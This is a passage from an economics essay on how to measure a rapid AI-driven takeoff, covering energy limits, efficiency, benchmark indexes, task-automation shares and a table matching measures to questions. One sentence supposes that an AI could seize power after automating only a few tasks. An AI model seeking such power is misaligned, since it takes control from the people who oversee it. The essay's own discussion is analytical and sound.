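Energy use also provides a check on very high growth forecasts. People use roughly 20 terawatts of power, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, some 8,500 times as much. If energy use grew tenfold every year, it would exceed this supply of sunlight in about four years. At the 75,000-fold yearly growth in Trammell's comparison with octopuses, it would do so within ten months, unless the robots needed less and less energy per unit of output.

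Energy use can mislead mainly because efficiency improves. An LED bulb gives about as much light as an old 60-watt bulb but uses around 9 watts, so a country that replaced all its bulbs would have the same light and use less power. Similarly, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI computing tripled in 2025 while its quality-adjusted output rose about 24-fold. An abrupt improvement in algorithms could transform what AI does without changing how much electricity it uses.

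Energy use can also rise without benefiting people, for example in a war. And it would capture almost none of the benefit of the longevity pill, which takes very little energy to make.

### What AI can do and how much work it does

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, can measure an AI system's abilities before the system has any effect on the economy, so they give a much earlier sign of a takeoff than GDP does. An index that combines many benchmarks is less sensitive to the quirks of any one test, but its units have no natural meaning, so a rise from 100 to 110 points does not mean that AI has become 10% more useful.

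Scores from a single test can also give a false impression of how fast AI is improving. An AI that improves from 90% to 99% gains only nine points but makes a tenth as many mistakes. Those nine points may matter more than the first ninety to a business that can use the system only when it makes very few mistakes.

When researchers replace a test that has become too easy, they can connect old scores to new ones if the same AI systems get middling scores on both tests. If one generation of AI fails almost every question on the new test and the next answers almost all of them correctly, researchers can tell that there was a large jump but not how large it was. A new good that is cheap from the start poses a similar problem.

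High scores do not show that anyone uses the system. The share of tasks that AI has automated is a more informative measure of use, but only if analysts separate the tasks AI does from those it could do. Acemoglu made this distinction in his forecast by counting only the tasks that firms would find it profitable to automate.

The share also depends on the list of tasks. Suppose AI takes over work that filled half of all working hours, and people move to other jobs. AI has then automated 50% of the work on the old list, but none of the work on a new list of what people do now. The two figures differ for the same reason that old and new prices give different growth rates, and they diverge sooner if people change jobs sooner. An analyst can avoid confusion by keeping the old list fixed and publishing the hours people spend on each task beside it.

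Even when measured accurately, the share of tasks automated is a poor guide to output. If the least productive tasks limit output, the last few tasks to be automated can matter most. The share is also a poor warning of lost control, since an AI might need to perform only a few tasks to seize power.

### Which measure fits which question

The table includes GDP-B, the survey-based addition to GDP for free and new goods.

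| Question | Measure | How sudden change can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the economy produce for sale? | Chained real GDP, with prices and quantities by product | Index formulas diverge, and cheap new goods barely count |
| What are free goods worth to their users? | GDP-B | There may be no survey from before the good arrived |
| How much better are people's lives? | VSL growth plus time preference minus the interest rate | Interest rates miss surprises, and official VSLs follow income |
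| What are longer lives worth? | Health capital, reported with life expectancy | Income jumps once and then collapses, and the VSL fits large changes badly |
| How large is the physical economy? | Energy use | Better efficiency hides growth |
| What can AI do? | Benchmark indexes | Old and new tests may have no scores in common |
| How much work does AI do? | Share of a fixed list of tasks, weighted by hours | The list goes out of date, and the last tasks may matter most |
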